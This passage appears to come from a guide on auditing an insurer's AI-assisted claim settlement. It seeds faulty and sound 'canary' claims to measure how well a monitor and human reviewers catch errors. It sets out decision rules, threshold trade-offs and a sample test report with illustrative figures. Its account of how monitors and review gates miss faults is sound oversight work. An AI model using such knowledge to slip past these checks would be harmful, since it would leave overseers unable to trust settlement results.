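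The insurer should decide what it will do about a bad result before it has one. US clinical laboratories already work this way. Their procedure manuals must set out the corrective action for a failed control, a sample with a known value that they test alongside patients' samples, according to the federal regulations on eCFR. These rules could suit the insurer:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Five or more misses in a week, but most come from one template or have a doubtful right answer | Run a new test with 20 faulty canaries from unused templates |
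| Most reviewers open the right document and still miss the same kind of fault | Retrain the team on that fault, and check how the screen displays it |
| The catch rate drops clearly on days with long queues | Hire more reviewers or give each one fewer claims |
| Many faulty canaries score just below the monitor's threshold | Lower the threshold, once there are enough reviewers for the extra claims |
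| The monitor misses most faults of one kind or never receives the claims | Halt automatic settlement for the affected claims until a new batch passes |
| A second batch confirms that the catch rate has fallen | Review past claims back to the last good result |

Lowering the monitor's threshold without adding reviewers may not stop any more faulty claims. Suppose the monitor sends ten reviewers 1,000 claims a week, of which ten are faulty, and they stop eight of the faulty ones. A lower threshold sends them 1,500 claims, of which 16 are faulty. If they still caught 80% of the faulty claims, they would stop about 13. But they would have 13 minutes per claim instead of 20, and if their catch rate fell to 50%, they would still stop only eight.

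Stopping all automatic settlement is rarely feasible. Checking 9,000 claims a week by hand would take 3,000 hours, or about 90 reviewers' work. If the logs show that policy dates stopped reaching the monitor, the insurer can hold only the claims on policies that began or ended recently. It shouldn't wait for a second batch of canaries, because the logs already prove the fault.

When a control fails, *§ 42.493.1282 Standard*, as published by FindLaw, requires a clinical laboratory to evaluate all patient results from the failed run and since the last acceptable one. The insurer's review of past claims should likewise start from the last good batch, not from the day of the alarm, because performance may have declined earlier. But unlike the laboratory, the insurer should wait for a confirmed fall in the catch rate rather than act on a single missed canary, because reviewers who catch 80% of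 faults will miss one in five even in a normal week.

The insurer often won't have to reread every claim. If reviewers have been missing lapsed policies, software can list each payment for damage that occurred after the policy ended. Inflated bills are harder to search for, so a person may have to look at all the larger ones. The insurer should first check payments that haven't yet left the bank, then claims that may have been wrongly refused, since those customers may be paying for repairs themselves.

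### The test report

A report on the four weeks could look like this. Its 95% intervals treat every canary as independent and don't correct for shared templates.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Period | March 1 to 28, 2027, with no change to the AI or the monitor |
| Faulty canaries at the review gate | 80 injected, 64 catches, 16 misses |
| Catch rate for the review step | 80% (70% to 87%) |
| Source of the catches | 52 rejections by reviewers, 12 by senior colleagues after a referral |
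| Sound canaries at the review gate | 80 injected, 2 void, 4 wrongly refused |
| False-alarm rate | 5% (2% to 12%) |
| Discoveries | 5 faulty canaries, all caught, and 2 sound ones |
| Catch rate without discoveries | 79% (68% to 86%) |
| Void canaries | 2, each with a policy document missing from the file |
| Containment failures | None, with all 160 canaries accounted for |
| Suspended weeks | None |
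| Estimated real faults | 40 if they are as easy to catch as canaries, 53 if reviewers catch 60% of them |
| Second review of real claims | 400 claims, 1 missed fault, too few to choose between the two estimates |

An appendix should break the counts down by kind of fault and separate wrong payments from wrong refusals. It should also list each decision that followed, with the person responsible and the date of the next test. It should report the number of containment failures even when that number is zero, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether there were none or nobody checked.

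The test team should send this report to the people who signed the authorisation and keep it apart from the insurer's business figures. The 16 missed canaries don't represent wrong payments, and the figure of 40 real faults is an estimate, so neither belongs in the accounts. A catch rate shown beside sales and costs on a manager's dashboard can also become a target, and the easiest way to meet it is to ask for easier canaries. The business figures should include the 32 real faults that reviewers stopped and the one that the second review found, because these concern actual customers.
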